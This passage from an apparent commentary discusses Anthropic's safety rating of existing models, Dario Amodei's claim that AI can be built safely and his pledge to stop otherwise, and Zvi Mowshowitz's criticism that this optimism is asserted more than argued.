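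The decision is consistent with the "low" rating in August, which applied only to models that already existed. Nobody can test a model's objective before the model is trained, so Anthropic was preparing for a range of possible results. But Amodei's broader position still depends on his estimate that it is possible to build AI safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.
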